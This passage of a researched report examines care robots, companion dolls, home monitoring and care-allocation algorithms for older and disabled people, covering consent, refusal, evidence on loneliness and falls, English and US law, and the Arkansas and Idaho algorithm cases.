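The result is moderately encouraging for a resident who refuses a robot, because the average home with robots had more staff available to lift her, though they may have worked fewer hours and known her less well. The survey covered homes and their staff, so it cannot show how many residents refused.

### South Korea's dolls and speakers

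South Korean local governments lend robots to people who live alone. *SILVER FRIEND* (Kim, 2019) describes an early scheme that gave smart speakers to 90 older people in government-purchased rental housing, to relieve loneliness and to call for help in an emergency. The telecoms company SK led it in partnership with public bodies. Dolls have since become common. The company Hyodol makes a talking doll of the same name, shaped like a small grandchild, and counts about 14,500 in use, including dolls that people own and dolls in nursing homes (The Star, 2026, *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*). Other makers supply similar devices, and a health ministry pilot gave 100 robot dogs to older people in South Jeolla province (Kim, 2026, *AI robot dogs show clear results in easing depression among elderly*).

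People usually get a doll through a local welfare centre or on a nurse's recommendation. Care workers from the centre install it and explain how to use it. Some centres first lend the doll for three months, according to The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026). Hyodol's chief executive told AFP, in a report carried by The Star, that users agree beforehand to let welfare workers hear certain recordings about their sleep, mood, meals and pain. Someone can therefore accept the doll without knowing how much their care worker will learn from it.

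Neither the company nor the municipalities seem to have published how many people decline a doll or give it back. The best available figure comes from the United States, where Lee, Yun and Park (2024), in *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, offered free Hyodol dolls to 41 older immigrants. Six returned the doll within a week. Given the choice after four months, 11 of the other 35 also gave it back, so 17 of the 41 (41%) returned it.

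Most of the 11 people who returned the doll at the end could apparently use it well but didn't care for it. They rated its usability 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.7 among those who kept it, but their ratings for how much they used and liked it averaged 2.4, compared with 4.6.

Older people give up talking devices without faces at somewhat lower rates. In *Using Smart Speaker Technology for Health and Well-being*, 11 of 39 participants did not keep their speaker, three of them because they could not maintain an internet connection. In *Lessons Learned From the SoBeezy Program for Older Adults*, 32 of 109 left a year-long voice-assistant programme early. These figures leave out anyone who declined to take part in the first place.

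Refusal may well be rarer in a Korean municipality than in Lee and colleagues' study. Participants in the study could return the doll to a visiting researcher without consequence, but a woman in Seoul might hesitate to disappoint the centre that also arranges her home help. The doll's design also discourages refusal. The company designed it to seem dependent, because many older Koreans feel empty once nobody needs them, and its lines include "Next time you go out, please take me with you!" Jin Deok-soon, who borrowed a Hyodol for three months, told The Korea Herald that she had become too attached to return it.

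Attachment is a good reason to keep something, but a trial period is supposed to let people find out whether they want a product, and it protects them less when the product creates the wish to keep it. On the other hand, Kim Choong-ki, who got his doll two years ago, was annoyed at first by its repeated reminders about meals and medicine, but he now wakes earlier and goes out for walks. If he had returned it in the first week, he would have lost something he came to value.

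Human visits continue in at least part of the Korean programme. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, studied 278 people who had the doll alongside visiting home care. Care workers in Seoul's Guro district told the news site Rest of World that maintaining the dolls added to their workload but was worth it, according to slapmybot's *Bury me with my Hyodol*. In those places, a person who declines the doll should still see her care worker. It is much less certain that she would see the worker as often in five years, because the government subsidises such technology to deal with a staff shortage (*Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*).

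In Jung and colleagues' study, the number of people at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51 after about six months with the doll. Average loneliness fell only from 44.0 to 41.3, on a scale from 20 to 80. The study had no control group, and participants also received home care and video interviews about their mental health. The first survey took place in winter and the second between July and November, when people may feel better anyway. The 14 participants whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms did not improve significantly, though 14 people are too few to rule out an improvement.

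### New York's ElliQ programme

New York State lends older people a tabletop robot called ElliQ, which looks like a lamp, starts conversations and gives reminders. The State Office for the Aging has placed about 750 of the roughly 900 units it acquired, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026). WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) reports that the initial rollout of just over 800 robots cost $1.4 million over two years, which is about $1,750 each. Washington was the first state to allow reimbursement for ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to Pluribus News' *As America’s population ages, states are looking to AI*.

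Nobody gets an ElliQ robot by default. County case managers look for clients who might benefit and ask them questions such as how often they feel that no one knows them well. They exclude people with dementia and consult any caregivers. The robot needs Wi-Fi and speaks only English, so some lonely New Yorkers could not accept one even if they wanted to.

Returning the robot is also easy. ElliQ's sign-up page, *Check your eligibility now*, tells people in state programmes that the robot is on a free lease and that they can call customer support or their case manager to have it collected at no charge. The page adds that the robot might suit someone else better, which gives people who feel guilty about returning a gift an acceptable reason to do so.

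It is unclear how many people have used this option. The 150 or so robots not yet placed do not show how many people refused, since the agency may not have matched them with anyone. A client who refused would not normally lose human contact, because the robot is added to whatever she already has. For example, Martha Lipham, a wheelchair user in Elmira, got her ElliQ through a volunteer who was already visiting her to chat.

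The state reports a 95% reduction in loneliness. According to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), that result comes from 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days. Staff of the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, co-wrote the paper. The survey left out anyone who returned the robot in the first month, and there was no comparison group. The robot itself presented the survey, which may have made users who had grown fond of it reluctant to say it wasn't helping. The 95% can hardly mean that loneliness almost disappeared, and may well be the share of users who felt less lonely.

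In a wider survey of 173 ElliQ users, some of them in New York, 80% felt less lonely with the robot and 56% said it helped them connect with other people. Respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents. The survey is decent evidence that many people who keep an ElliQ like it, but not of how a typical 83-year-old would feel if her case manager offered her one.

### Lost contact, deception and lost control

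The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that owners can benefit much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is. His 2006 paper with Linda Sparrow, *In the Hands of Machines?*, added that robots cannot give older people the recognition and respect they need from others, and that budget pressure would lead institutions to replace staff with robots. Even a floor-cleaning robot could replace a cleaner whom a resident used to chat with.

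Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey share the worry about lost contact. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), they also warn that a person whom machines lift and move may feel like an object, with less control over her life. In a later paper quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, they suggest that relatives might spend less time with an older person if they come to think a robot is meeting her need for company. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended a Hyodol to one of her patients, told AFP that she had the same fear, although she had also seen the doll ease depression.

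Defenders of care robots mainly reply that some people would rather have a machine than a stranger help them on the toilet, and that there are too few human carers. Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson, in *Robot Caregivers* (2010), argue that robots can expand a person's freedom if designers and carers keep that as the aim. The Sharkeys partly agree, since they accept that a robot that the older person controls could make her more independent.

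The evidence on loneliness supports the defenders less than it seems to. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) notes that earlier reviews reached inconsistent findings and that many studies measured whether people accepted a device, not whether it made them less lonely. Even studies that do measure loneliness measure a feeling, while the Sharkeys are concerned with how much human contact a person has. A robot could reduce both loneliness and contact. Lipham used to enjoy bingo night at her apartment complex but skipped it to stay in with ElliQ. Yoon Jae-duk, who has a Korean robot called Dasom, told The Korea Herald that he hurries home from the senior centre to talk to it. Both would probably report less loneliness, but they now see fewer people or see them for less time.

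These are individual stories, and others suggest the opposite. Rosemary Uzzo, another New York user, found a Facebook group of ElliQ owners and was planning to organise gatherings with them. A trial comparing the visits, calls and outings of people with and without a robot would properly test the worry that robots reduce human contact. Until somebody runs one, the critics have a plausible mechanism and a few examples, but no good estimate of how often this happens.

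Whether a care robot deceives its user depends partly on how the company has written its lines. Intuition Robotics' co-founder told WAMC that if a user says she loves ElliQ, it might joke about an overheating processor to remind her that it is a machine. Hyodol's script has the doll say "I love you". Lipham is fairly sure that ElliQ loves her anyway, so the jokes do not always work. But she knows that other people see only a robot, and it seems presumptuous to call her deluded. The objection about deception is much stronger for a person with dementia who takes a seal or a doll for a living creature. Somebody who does not know what she has accepted has not really agreed to it, and she is unlikely to ask anyone to take it away. New York avoids the problem by screening such people out, but they were most of the residents in Wright's care home.

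The reply about intimate care is convincing, but only as a reason to offer people a machine. A man who feels humiliated when a young woman washes him has a good reason to prefer one, but his preference doesn't justify using it on the woman in the next room, who would rather have a person. The Korean and New York programmes cannot show how many people share his view, because their robots provide company and reminders, not intimate care.

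Care staff are scarce, and a Korean presidential committee has warned of a shortage of 990,000 care workers by 2043. It is doubtful whether robots make up for missing staff. The robots Wright studied needed people to run them, and Korean care workers spend time maintaining the dolls. Eggleston and colleagues found more staff in homes with robots, which counts against the Sparrows' prediction that robots would replace workers, and equally against a minister's hope of managing with fewer. On this evidence, the best case for robots is that they make care work bearable enough for people to stay in it, which is a good reason to buy them but not to cut staff.

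### When a home buys a robot instead of hiring

A resident who is allowed to refuse a care robot can still lose that choice if the home no longer has enough staff to provide the care by hand. Suppose a home has two night workers, and it takes both of them to lift a heavy man. When one leaves, the home buys a lifting machine that a single worker can operate and does not fill the post. The home's consent policy is unchanged, so the man may still refuse the machine, and the remaining worker will respect that. But she can't safely lift him alone, so he waits for the day shift or gives in because he needs the toilet.

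The same thing can happen with company. A council might give a woman a doll, then cut her weekly visits to one a fortnight, reasoning that the doll checks on her every day. If she then returns the doll, she doesn't get the weekly visits back, because the council has already given the worker's hours to somebody else. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) describes the dolls as a first line of defence for carers who can't be with every client all day. That is a sensible use, but it also makes longer gaps between visits easier to justify.

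The accounts of these three deployments give little direct evidence that anyone has made such a swap. The Japanese survey suggests that swaps were not usual in 2017, although some homes could have cut staff even as the average rose. Swaps would also be hard to detect. If a home advertises for a night worker for six months, finds nobody and buys a machine, it dismisses no one and its staff numbers stay the same. Someone choosing a care home would learn more by asking how many people work at night, and how many of them are needed to lift her without the machine.

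## Who can refuse monitoring at home or in a care home?

An older person who understands what a sensor does can refuse to have it in her home, or in her room in a care home. If she can no longer make that decision, somebody else makes it for her, and in England that person must consider her wishes but need not follow them. Many refusals never become legal disputes, because a daughter or a social worker first persuades her to accept the sensor.

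### From a sensor to a telephone call

Most home monitoring is passive, so the older person doesn't have to press a button or wear anything. McKnight's, a trade publication on elder care, describes a Swiss system with a motion sensor in every room, a sensor under the mattress, and a way to detect when someone opens the refrigerator or the front door. A base station analyses the signals and alerts a caregiver or an alarm centre if, for example, someone gets up at night and doesn't return to bed.

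The software compares the person's movements each day with her usual routine. It can detect that nobody has come through the bedroom door by ten, but not whether she has fallen or stayed the night with her sister. Over several weeks, the same signals can also show a slower change, such as more trips to the bathroom.

Other devices collect more. A camera shows a relative or care worker the room. An acoustic monitor in a care home detects a shout or a thud and alerts the night staff. A location tracker shows where someone has gone outdoors. Companion robots may pass on information too. Some newer devices show people only as silhouettes. In *I had eyes on me to help me* (2026), an interview study of people with mild cognitive impairment, many participants at first worried about being monitored while undressed, but the silhouettes quickly reassured them. One 73-year-old man still felt that a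 device tracking how he walked "steps on your privacy a little".

Monitoring can also feel less intrusive than the alternative. *Stakeholder Perspectives on In-home Passive Remote Monitoring to Support Aging in Place*, a study of a publicly funded service in New Brunswick, Canada, found that clients themselves had few privacy worries. One client felt safer than when care workers held a key to everybody's door.

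### Who said no to QuietCare

Clara Berridge, a social work researcher at the University of Washington, studied six subsidised apartment buildings for older people in an American city. For six years, the non-profit landlord had offered residents a monitoring system called QuietCare for $5 to $15 a month. Four sensors tracked movement and doors, and a fifth tracked temperature. After an alert, a call centre phoned the resident, then her family, and sometimes called an ambulance.

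Berridge, Chan and Choi (2019), in *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values*, interviewed 41 people: 20 residents (five of whom had stopped using the QuietCare monitoring system), 11 family members or other emergency contacts, and 10 staff. Only 23 residents were using QuietCare at the time, and eight had quit in the previous year.

None of the more than 200 Russian-speaking residents had accepted it, according to the social workers. Most already had an alarm button through Medicaid, and they wanted a person to help them. One social worker reported their view as "Why should I depend on a piece of plastic for my life?"

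Some Chinese and Korean residents did accept the sensors, but largely to please the social workers, who spoke their language and helped them deal with a world they often found hostile. "I think they accept it because I promoted it," one social worker said. These residents later gave up the system at the highest rate, mainly because false alarms disturbed their children, although the children had not complained. One Korean-speaking woman quit after firefighters broke down her door while she was out and the building's superintendent told her to pay for it.

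The explanations for these differences come mostly from staff, and no Russian-born resident took part in the interviews. But staff had little reason to exaggerate their own influence on the sign-ups, so that part of their account is believable. A resident's signature was therefore weak evidence that she wanted the sensors.

Residents also didn't know everything they had agreed to. The social workers avoided the words "monitor" and "image" when they described the system. *Breathing Room in Monitored Space* (Berridge, 2016), which drew on 49 interviews in the same buildings, found that staff who followed up an alert chose not to tell residents why, so residents could hardly object to what had been inferred about them. Staff feared that residents would feel watched and turn against the system, and they knew that many users didn't understand all it could do and would be alarmed.

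Some residents accepted monitoring but later resisted it. Berridge, in *Active subjects of passive monitoring*, describes some who quit and others who found creative ways to "misuse" the system. The designers had made assumptions about how older people live, and residents who lived differently had to put up with interruptions or change what they did. Staff and relatives cared mainly about safety and efficiency, while residents also cared about privacy, control and company.

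### Mothers and their adult children

Adult children tend to like monitoring more than their parents do. For *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) interviewed 18 women, with an average age of 77, who lived alone and had meals delivered, and 10 of their adult children. The meal service had invited only women with no sign of dementia. The interviewer described three devices to each person separately.

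Of the ten mothers with a child in the study, six were open to a location tracker, now or later, as were seven of the children. Three mothers and six children were open to motion sensors, and one mother and seven children to a camera. Whenever a mother and child disagreed, the child favoured the device. Three children were already considering a camera and said it would not affect their mother's privacy at all, but all three mothers strongly opposed one.

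One mother wanted to be able to get food she was not supposed to eat from the refrigerator without being monitored. Another had fallen in love and did not want her family to find out from a sensor. Many of the women worried about keeping relationships private, a risk that a son choosing a fall detector for his mother probably wouldn't think of.

After hearing a short description, every mother could explain each device in her own words. All ten children had expected their mothers not to understand how the devices worked, and seven thought full understanding wasn't important. Nine were confident that they could persuade their mothers to accept monitoring, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted."

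The sample is tiny and nobody had used the devices, so the exact numbers mean little. Some of the mothers might well have come to like a sensor, and some of the children had mixed feelings. But the children's mistake about their mothers' understanding matters a great deal, because a daughter who believes her mother can't follow an explanation is unlikely to offer one. The children will also probably make decisions for their mothers later.

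### Recording wishes before they are needed

Berridge has since developed a web tool, Let's Talk Tech, that guides a person with memory problems and a relative through common devices and records which ones the person would accept. In a pilot among people with mild Alzheimer's disease (Berridge 2024, *Let's Talk Tech*), 29 pairs completed it, 88% of those recruited. Afterwards, relatives knew the person's preferences better and felt more prepared to make decisions. The people with Alzheimer's improved their understanding of only two of the categories of technology.

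A randomised trial of the tool began in February 2025. Clinical Trials Finder's *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use* lists it as still recruiting, with plans to enrol 240 people and compare the tool with doing nothing. The last survey, three months after the first, asks how prepared people feel to make decisions. That is too early to show whether a daughter would still respect her mother's refusal of a camera two years later.

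A recorded refusal can have an effect only if the people who arrange care see it. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025) showed a sample report to 32 clinicians at four memory clinics, and 30 said they would want such reports for their patients. Of 15 relatives who had used the tool, ten wanted to share the report with other family members and eight with clinicians.

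### Does monitoring prevent falls, admissions or harm at night?

Overriding somebody's refusal is much easier to defend if monitoring keeps people safe, but the evidence that it does is limited. Patel and Gunnarsson (2012), in *A Passive Monitoring System in Assisted Living Facilities*, compared two similar American facilities over 12 months, one with QuietCare sensors and one without. The facility with sensors had significantly fewer falls per week, but only a trend towards fewer hospital admissions. Because the study compared only two facilities, another difference between them, such as a better night manager, could explain the result. Patel also worked for GE Healthcare, which made QuietCare.

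Larger randomised trials have not shown clear benefits. Steventon and colleagues (2013) followed 2,600 people in England and found that 46.8% of those with home sensors and alarms went into hospital within a year, against 49.2% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the ATTILA trial (Gathercole and colleagues, 2021), 495 people with dementia received either a full package of assistive technology or a basic one. The full package did not significantly delay the move into residential care. Sahota and colleagues (2014) tested bed and chair sensors with 1,839 patients on hospital wards and found no reduction in bedside falls.

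These trials tested older equipment. Newer systems that learn a person's routine may do better, but nobody has shown this yet. *Adopting and Embedding Home Sensors in Social Care* (2025), a study of three English councils that use home sensors, describes the evidence on effectiveness as limited to feasibility pilots.

The disappointing results are not very surprising, since a sensor usually reports a fall that has already happened. It may well shorten the time a person spends on the floor, which is a serious benefit if they live alone and somebody comes. In a care home, it may also spare residents from having a worker open their door every two hours to check on them. But a relative who wants to overrule a refusal can't just say that sensors prevent falls. The relative needs a reason specific to the person refusing, such as that he went out in his pyjamas on two nights last winter.

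### Who decides in England

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, England's main law on the subject, presumes that an adult can make his own decisions and does not treat an unwise decision as proof that he can't. He lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up or communicate a choice. Whoever then decides for him must act in his best interests, after considering his past and present wishes and whether a less restrictive option would do. A relative has no authority to decide just by being next of kin, but an attorney whom the person appointed for health and welfare does. The Court of Protection settles disputes.

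The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects care services in England, expects a provider that uses surveillance to document residents' consent, review it regularly and make clear that nobody will be disadvantaged for refusing. If a resident lacks capacity, the provider should document a best-interests decision. CQC's *Using surveillance in your care service* tells providers to inform everyone affected by open surveillance, but says only that they may need consent "in some circumstances". *Updated guidance on CCTV surveillance cameras in care settings*, from the care providers' association HCPA, is stricter and says that a home with cameras must obtain its residents' consent. A resident therefore has a less certain claim against a camera in the corridor than against one in her bedroom.

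### A camera in a shared room

Suppose two women share a room in an English care home. One has advanced dementia, and her son wants a camera above her bed because he has found bruises on her arms. The other, Joan, understands what he wants and does not want a stranger to see her in her nightdress.

The home, or an attorney if there is one, can decide whether a camera is in the mother's best interests, but that decision covers only the mother. As long as Joan has capacity, nobody can consent for her, and the standard is her present wishes. Illinois law requires a roommate's consent and makes the home try to rearrange the rooms if the roommate refuses. English law gives Joan no express veto, but if the home runs the camera, it must justify recording her under data protection law, and she can object. If the council arranged or pays for her place, she can also rely on her human right to a private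 life. A home probably could not justify a bedroom camera against Joan's will when it could move one of the women instead.

The son might hide a camera himself. If staff find it, the home must still give his mother the same standard of care, even if he has broken its contract, according to CQC's *Surveillance equipment placed by people in your care or their relatives* (2025). This protects his mother from reprisals but doesn't help Joan, who could take legal action if she felt the recording breached her rights. CQC warns families that staff or visitors could do the same.

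*CCTV in care homes*, a guide for families, suggests considering more frequent checks or a sensor mat before a camera. Neither would show whether staff are handling the mother roughly, so the son should also report the bruises to the council, which has a duty to investigate suspected abuse. The guide adds that if a camera would capture washing or toileting, a best-interests decision may not be enough and the Court of Protection may have to rule.

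If Joan also had dementia, the home would need a separate decision for her, because HCPA requires one for each person who cannot consent. The camera would have to be in Joan's own interests, and a camera installed to protect someone else will rarely meet that test.

### A sensor that its owner keeps taking down

A man with dementia agreed to motion sensors two years ago, when he still understood them. Now he takes the hall sensor off the wall and puts it in a drawer. His daughter puts it back, and the next day he takes it down again.

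The first step is to find out whether he can make this decision now. If someone explains the sensor simply and he can say that he knows it is there in case he falls but he won't have it in the house, he probably has capacity. If he does, his present refusal settles the matter, and the agreement from two years ago doesn't bind him.

If he lacks capacity, his attorney decides, if he has one with that power. Otherwise the decision falls to whoever proposes to put the sensor back, who may be his daughter or a council worker. Whoever decides must act in his best interests. His old agreement, his present behaviour and any written statement he made all count, but none is conclusive. Even a written refusal would not be binding, because the Act makes advance refusals binding only for medical treatment. In England, a report from a tool like Let's Talk Tech would therefore count as evidence but would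 not bind whoever decides.

His earlier agreement should count for less than the daughter may think if he gave it before he had lived with a sensor. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, a paper on the design of Let's Talk Tech, cites research suggesting that older people find it hard to appreciate beforehand what monitoring will be like. If he lived with the sensors contentedly for a year, his agreement is better evidence of what he wants. His behaviour also needs interpreting, because he may be objecting or just tidying away a plastic box that he doesn't recognise.

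The daughter could leave the hall sensor down for two weeks and see whether he settles. If he has never gone out at night or had a fall, she has little reason to put it back, because the general evidence is weak. If he has twice gone out in the cold, a sensor on the front door alone might be justified, since it would show when he goes out and leave the rest of his day private. Hiding sensors would end the argument, but it would also remove his only remaining way of saying no. She should do it only if the danger is serious and open methods have failed.

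### Accept the sensors or move into a care home

An 82-year-old woman rents a flat and receives council-funded home care, including a night worker who helps her to the toilet. The council proposes to replace the night worker with sensors and a call centre. It says that if she refuses, it will pay for a care home instead.

A person with mental capacity decides whether to have sensors in their home, and the council cannot move them into a care home against their will. But the council decides how to meet their care needs. The Care Act 2014 requires it to involve the person and take all reasonable steps to agree a plan with them. If two arrangements would both meet the person's needs, the council may then choose the cheaper one, even if the person prefers the other.

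Elaine McDonald's case shows how little choice this can leave a person who refuses. She needed help to reach the toilet at night, but her London council withdrew her night carer and offered incontinence pads. She was not incontinent and considered this an affront to her dignity. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court upheld the council's decision. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the council had breached her right to a private life, but only for the period before it properly reassessed her needs. Her case arose under older legislation, but the Care Act also lets councils take cost into account.

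The tenant's best argument is therefore that sensors can detect a fall on the way to the toilet but can't help her walk there. If her assessment records a need for physical help at night, an alert to a call centre does not meet it, and she can challenge the plan without relying on privacy. If she needs only reassurance that someone will notice a fall, the council has a stronger case.

If she lacks capacity, someone must decide in her best interests whether she should stay at home with sensors or move. Her wish to stay at home will count for a lot, and she may well mind a motion sensor less than losing her flat. But the Supreme Court held in *N v ACCG* (2017) that the Court of Protection can choose only between the available options, so the judge cannot order the council to fund a night worker if it has lawfully declined to.

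Accepting sensors may later affect a tenant's care and where she can live. Berridge's *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring* (2018) lists less hands-on care and reduced access to services among the possible risks of monitoring. At Oregon Health and Science University, Katherine Wild and other researchers installed monitors in independent-living apartments to detect when residents needed a higher level of care. Such monitoring could get a tenant help earlier, but it could equally give the council grounds for saying she can no longer live at home. Before she agrees, she should ask who will see the data and whether the council will use it to reassess her.

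## What do disability-rights critics object to?

Since the 1970s, disabled activists have argued that people who need daily help should decide what help they get, when they get it and who provides it. They object to AI-mediated care mainly because it often gives these decisions to whoever runs the software.

### Control over one's own support

Critics rely on two articles of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a 2006 treaty. One of them, Article 12, says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, so the law must recognise their decisions and governments must give them the support they need to decide. The committee that monitors the treaty adds that when a person's wishes are unclear, others should follow the best interpretation of those wishes, not their own view of the person's best interests. English law is less strict and lets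 a daughter or council worker put back a home sensor that a man with dementia keeps taking down. Several governments reject the committee's reading, and it is hard to apply to a man who wants to be safe but also wants the sensor gone.

Article 19 gives disabled people an equal right to live in the community, choose where and with whom they live, and have access to personal assistance. In 2017 the committee explained that the signs of an institution go beyond the kind of building and include rigid routines, supervision, and having no say over who helps you.

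By this standard, a woman can live in her own flat and still be under a kind of institutional control. An app records when her carer arrives, she stays in because the app requires the carer to be at her address, and a score that nobody can explain determines how many hours of care she gets. The comparison has limits, because she can still lock her door and choose her own supper, but it explains why critics object even to a system that works properly.

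The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, so Americans can't sue under it. The nearest American equivalent is *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), in which the Supreme Court held that keeping disabled people in institutions without good reason is discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Lois Curtis and Elaine Wilson sued because a Georgia mental hospital kept them there although they could have lived in the community. *When Verification is Also Surveillance*, an article from the research institute Data & Society, connects their case to the tracking of home carers. It argues that tracking a carer also tracks her client, especially if they are relatives, and that a state could later use the data to restrict access to Medicaid.

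### Logging every home visit

This tracking is called electronic visit verification (EVV). Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, states must require an electronic record of every Medicaid-funded home visit for personal care, such as bathing and dressing, or home health services, such as nursing. Carers typically check in on a phone app when they arrive and check out when they leave.

The record must show the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the place, and when it began and ended. CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that states do not have to use GPS. A carer can instead call an automated line from the client's landline. States need to know where a visit starts and stops, but not where the client goes in between. However, they may collect more to prevent fraud, and many of the features critics dislike most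 are additions made for that purpose.

California's app takes a GPS reading only at the start and end of a visit, according to the California Department of Developmental Services' *EVV FAQs* (2021). By contrast, a disabled writer on the health site The Mighty (2018) complained that Ohio had issued smartphone devices that clients had to take everywhere. OnLabor's *Electronic visit verification surveils homecare workers and clients* describes how some states' apps draw a boundary around the client's home and require the carer to be inside it when she clocks in or out. This makes it hard for a client to have her carer meet her elsewhere, such as at the library. In a 2020 survey that OnLabor cites, clients said they left home less often because they feared breaking these restrictions. Other systems verify the carer's identity using biometrics such as her face or voice.

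The most detailed research on electronic visit verification (EVV) is by Alexandra Mateescu of Data & Society, who interviewed advocates, activists, and twenty workers and service recipients around the country. *Electronic Visit Verification* reports that the systems eroded support that disabled and older people depend on, and left workers and clients with extra work that nobody acknowledged. *Working against the Clock* (Mateescu 2024) adds that the check-ins produce detailed records of clients' lives and habits and constrain their daily movements. The interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but they do show that a programme meant to keep people out of institutions can also confine them to their homes.

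The case for EVV is that some carers bill for visits they never make. This harms clients as well as taxpayers, since someone who can't get out of bed without help needs somebody to notice when a carer doesn't come. Arkansas tells its clients that the system "protects you", and it may protect someone with dementia who can't remember who visited. But the savings look modest. *The Real Story Behind Electronic Visit Verification*, a critical blog post by Carr, cites a government projection of $290 million nationwide over ten years. Carr also calls widespread fraud in personal care a myth, but a low projection isn't enough to support that claim. Even if fraud is common, preventing it requires only proof that a carer visited, so there is no need to record where the client went afterwards.

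### Who can decline

Neither the client nor the carer has a general right to decline EVV. Arkansas's information sheet for clients, *EVV Personal Care Services FAQs for Beneficiaries*, says, "Your caregiver will use EVV". A carer who refuses risks not being paid, and a client who refuses would normally have to find another way to pay for her care.

The main exemption is for carers who live with the person they help. The federal agency reasons that someone who lives in the house does not make an "in-home visit". But states may include live-in carers anyway, according to NASDDDS's *CMS Guidance Addresses Significant EVV Questions*, a summary from an association of state disability directors. A mother paid to look after her adult son may therefore be exempt in one state but have to clock in at home in another.

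The same guidance allows more privacy without a full exemption. When part of a visit takes place outside the home, a state can record the location as just "home" or "community". But it can't rely on web timesheets alone, even if both carer and client sign them, because it couldn't independently check what they entered.

The federal requirement also does not apply in nursing homes or in group homes with round-the-clock service. The reason is administrative, since Medicaid usually pays such homes by the day, not by the visit. But a disabled person can therefore avoid the log by moving into the kind of place that home care is supposed to keep her out of.

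A state can decline to comply with the electronic visit verification requirements, but it then loses up to one percentage point of federal funding for the services concerned, or up to $1 million a year on $100 million of care. The requirements were in full effect in May 2026, according to the Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association's *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification* (2026).

### How Arkansas cut Bradley Ledgerwood's hours

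Critics object to software that decides how much care a client should receive at least as strongly as they object to EVV, which monitors the care she already receives. The best-known American example of such software comes from Arkansas.

For about 17 years, a state nurse visited each disabled client and used her own judgement to set the weekly hours of help. In January 2016 an algorithm began setting the hours instead. The nurse still asked the client 286 questions, but the software sorted the client into one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed number of weekly hours, from six to 81. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier.

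Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity. His weekly care allowance fell from 56 hours to 32. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records similar cuts for the six people who sued with him. Louella Jones's hours fell from 40 to 19, and she testified that she had sat in soiled clothing and gone without food because she couldn't prepare meals.

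According to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, the state argued that the algorithm was more objective than its nurses. Recipients replied that the state had little evidence that the nurses were biased. By May 2016, the algorithm had reduced care hours for 47% of clients and raised them for 43%. The claimants' lawyers believed that the most severely disabled people lost the most, but they based this on the roughly 100 people who had come to them for help, a group unlikely to include people whose hours had gone up.

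The state's inability to explain the system was more damaging. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the claimants' lawyers, reports that the state admitted losing the data it had used to set the hours for each tier. Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. In a federal trial, the state's software and the founder of the underlying system produced different results for the same client.

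### What the Arkansas courts ordered

In that federal trial, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, the court ruled in 2016 that the state's notice to Ethel Jacobs was inadequate, and ordered the state to explain cuts in plain terms. But the court dismissed her claim that the state had no ascertainable standards for deciding her care.

Ledgerwood and the others sued in state court over how Arkansas introduced the algorithm. The state had told the public about the programme's new name and a pay rise for personal care, but its official notice did not mention the algorithm. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven clients' hours. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the state from using the algorithm on anyone until it properly adopted the rule, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* records.

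The state responded with an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. The trial judge held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding five to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court*. So the May 2018 ruling entitled clients only to proper notice of an algorithm, and the state could keep using one if it gave that notice.

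Arkansas replaced the system in January 2019 with another that also ran nurses' answers through an algorithm. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer for the claimants, the new system found 30% of clients ineligible for any care. Under Medicaid rules, a client who appeals in time keeps her services until the hearing. Three clients appealed in time but still lost services for two to three months, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). The state called this a mistake. It settled in 2023 for $460,000, including legal costs, and agreed to improve the programme for all roughly 11,000 clients (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements*, 2023).

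### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor filled in a form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and the software adjusted a base figure for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments. She had to plan her care within the final figure.

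Some participants' budgets fell by as much as 42%, according to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News. The formula was based on poor data, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's judgment in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). The state began with 3,512 records but could use only 733, because the rest had missing or wrong information. One record listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The usable records also underrepresented one region of the state.

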